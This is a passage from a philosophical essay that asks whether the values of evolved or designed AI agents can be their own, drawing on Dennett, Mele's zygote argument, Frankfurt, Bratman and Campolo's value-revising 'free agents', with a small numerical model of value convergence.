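Dennett accepts that conclusion. He thinks all purposes are derived, and that this makes ours no less real. In *Postscript, 1994*, he recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

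Dennett admits that the two cases differ in that a conscious engineer planned the robot, while nobody planned us. An evolved AI would fall somewhere between the two. It would come from selection, as we did, but people would have set up the selection, perhaps with a purpose in mind.

The philosopher Fred Dretske replied that a robot's states could acquire meaning of their own through what it learned after it was built, but could not have such meaning from the start. On this view, the learned habits of Kanagawa and Doya's prey might be their own, but not their inherited fear. Dennett accepts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that nothing marks the end of learning, so any line between the two periods is arbitrary. Dennett also thinks Dretske's view handles instinct badly. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the purpose of this behaviour is clear even though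 the chick has not learned it and surely has no idea what it is for.

Froese and Ziemke can accept much of Dennett's argument. In their view, our goals belong to us because we have to keep ourselves in existence, not because nobody gave us those goals. Ordinary robots, they claim, don't have to keep themselves in existence. Dennett's robot has to find energy to do its job, but if it ran out, its body would remain and an engineer could restart it. So it may lack what they think matters. Dennett's story does rule out the simpler argument that a machine's goals can't be its own because they came from somewhere else.

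### A life planned from the first cell

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a case in which the designer's control is as complete as possible. The universe is deterministic, so the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out how to build a fertilised egg that will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she assembles it atom by atom in a woman's body. The man, Ernie, is healthy and self-controlled. Nobody coerces him, and he does what Diana planned because he has thought about it and judged it best.

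Kearns (2012), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, sets out the argument that Mele builds on this case:

1. Because of how his zygote was produced in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
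3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody acts freely or is morally responsible.

Premise 1 rests mostly on the intuition that Ernie is rather like a robot that Diana programmed. To support premise 2, Mele imagines a second deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in the normal way and grows into a man who does exactly what Ernie does. Neither man had any say in what produced his zygote or in the laws of nature, so it is hard to see why one should be freer than the other. Mele does not fully endorse the conclusion, but the argument keeps him from accepting compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if determinism is true.

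Freedom and responsibility are not quite the same as having values of one's own. But someone who thinks Ernie isn't responsible for his act, because Diana planned it, will probably also doubt that the values behind it are his.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess named Diana creates a zygote because she can deduce what the resulting person will do decades later. The designer of a simulated world can plan an outcome without her intelligence, by rerunning a seed because its agents shared food the first time. If such planning takes away an agent's freedom, the agents in the second run lack a freedom that those in the first run had, although the two runs are identical and no test of the agents could detect the difference. If that seems absurd, then a value the designer picked can be as much the agents' own as one that surprised the designer.

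Kearns objects that Mele's argument works only if we leave unclear why Ernie isn't free. If the reason is determinism alone, premise 1 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If the reason is partly that Diana manipulated him, premise 2 fails, because ordinary people differ from Ernie in that respect. This is a good objection to the argument as a proof, but it doesn't settle whether Ernie is free.

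Kearns also changes the story so that every few seconds Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated. By luck this never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. His actions are no longer determined, but he doesn't seem much freer. Adding chance to a designer's plan may therefore do little to make an agent's values its own.

### Does an agent's past matter?

Other critics reject one of Mele's premises. Schlosser argues that a closer look at the Diana story shows premise 2 to be false. *Zygote Argument Remixed* attacks premise 1, using a version of the story in which an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie with specific plans for what he will do. Their intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for his act thirty years later, and on this view Diana's would be too.

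These replies reflect a disagreement about whether an agent's responsibility depends on its history at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the disagreement by contrasting weight with sunburn. We can find an object's weight without knowing how it got that weight, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Some philosophers think responsibility is like weight, and others think it is more like a sunburn.

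Harry Frankfurt is the clearest example of the first group. He thinks a person acts freely when they are moved by desires they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. Even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, Frankfurt thinks that person would be responsible for their later actions. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether those circumstances arose naturally or someone planned them. On this view, if an evolved agent could reflect on its desires and fully endorse them, its designer's plans would not make those desires any less its own.

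Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Harris shows why it is hard to ignore a person's history altogether. Watson described how Harris callously murdered two boys, and then the abuse and cruelty that had filled most of Harris's life. Learning about this past tends to make people less certain about how to blame Harris, even though Watson didn't suggest that it had left him unable to act responsibly.

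Michael Bratman's theory gives history a more specific role. He thinks an agent's deepest commitments are long-term policies that connect its past, present and future, so manipulation that breaks those connections undermines responsibility. This objection applies less to evolution than to retraining, because selection shapes an agent's inherited values before the agent exists and has any plans to interrupt. Changing the values of an agent that already has plans is more like giving a person a new character.

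Mele also thinks an agent's history matters, but his condition is negative and would rule out only the wrong kind of past. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a critical notice of his work, agrees that history matters but argues for a positive condition, under which the agent's past has to include something of the right kind. This could be harder for an evolved agent to meet, since it might require, for instance, a period in which the agent tried out its values and had a chance to change them.

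On almost any of these views, the values of Kanagawa and Doya's prey would not be the prey's own. Mele calls values that an agent can't give up "unsheddable" and stipulates that no such value moves Ernie to act. The prey's inherited weights are all unsheddable, because each animal keeps them for life and can't examine them. Bailey's Ents did lose their reward for coins, but only over generations, through a rule that changed what their children inherited.

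### Agents that revise their starting values

Campolo's *Free agents* describes an agent that could change its values by thinking about them. The designer chooses the agent's initial *evaluation*, which specifies how desirable each state of the world is. The agent also has a mental workspace where it can store, compare and alter information. It learns to use this workspace much as it learns to move about, by finding out what works. Its reasoning can then change the evaluation, so it may end up valuing something its designer did not have in mind.

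In one of Campolo's examples, a robot follows action rules written by its programmers. It also stores beliefs about what is valuable, which at first have no effect. A monitoring mechanism then detects when the robot's actions conflict with these beliefs, and replaces the original responses with ones that fit the beliefs better. The programmers have made the robot believe that yellow is the best colour, so it eventually chooses yellow shoes over red ones. Campolo would replace such arbitrary beliefs with ones the agent reached by its own reasoning.

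In another example, somebody tells a language model what objective it was trained on and asks which objective would make a model's answers more moral. They then train a new model on the suggested objective, and could repeat the process. If we count the person and the models as a single agent, that agent has used its reasoning to change its own objective.

This comes closer than evolution alone to what Lu and others mean by having values of one's own. But the designer still has influence. Campolo expects that an agent in a very simple environment would gain no advantage from reasoning, so it would never learn to reason and would keep the values it started with. The designer also provides the mechanism that makes the agent act on its beliefs, and Campolo grants that the agent may therefore not be "100% free". In reply to a reader, Campolo went further and said that no agent can be completely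 free of bias.

Another reader asked why such an agent would be freer than one with a fixed goal. Somebody still has to build the process that changes the goal, so designers would only be swapping the problem of choosing good values for that of choosing a good way to revise them. Campolo replied that in theory we can describe anything as following a fixed rule, since everything follows the laws of physics, but that it may be more useful to think of the agent's goals as changing. That seems fair as a description, but the agent's final values still depend just as much on the process its designer built.

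Steven Byrnes thinks Campolo pays too little attention to the starting evaluation, which Byrnes considers extremely important. He suspects that Campolo expects agents to reason their way to much the same values wherever they begin, and he disagrees. As an example, he mentions stories of people with sociopathy who, after attempts to teach them to care about others, understood other people's values better but used that knowledge to manipulate them.

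A simple model shows what is at stake. Let v measure an agent's concern for others, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (fully caring). Two designers start their agents at v = 0.1 and v = −0.1. Each time an agent reasons about its values, v moves a tenth of the way towards some end point. The table shows where the agents are after 20 revisions:

| Where reasoning leads | Agent that started at 0.1 | Agent that started at −0.1 |
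|---|---|---|
| Towards 1 for every agent | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Towards 1 if v is positive, towards −1 if v is negative | 0.89 | −0.89 |

In the first row, the designers' choices hardly matter by the end. In the second, a small initial difference has grown very large, because each agent judges new considerations by the values it already has.

Campolo expects some convergence but doesn't know how much, and proposes testing this with different environments and starting values. The answer affects one of Campolo's main arguments for these agents, that they could improve on the morality of their time. Campolo thinks a free agent built 500 years ago would have objected to witch-hunts if it had even a little moral understanding. But its designers might well have believed in witches and given it a starting evaluation that reflected this belief. If real agents behave as in the second row, it might have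 concluded that people needed better ways to find witches. It could have reasoned carefully at every step and stood by the result, so the conclusion might well have been its own, even though it depended on the starting evaluation its designers gave it.
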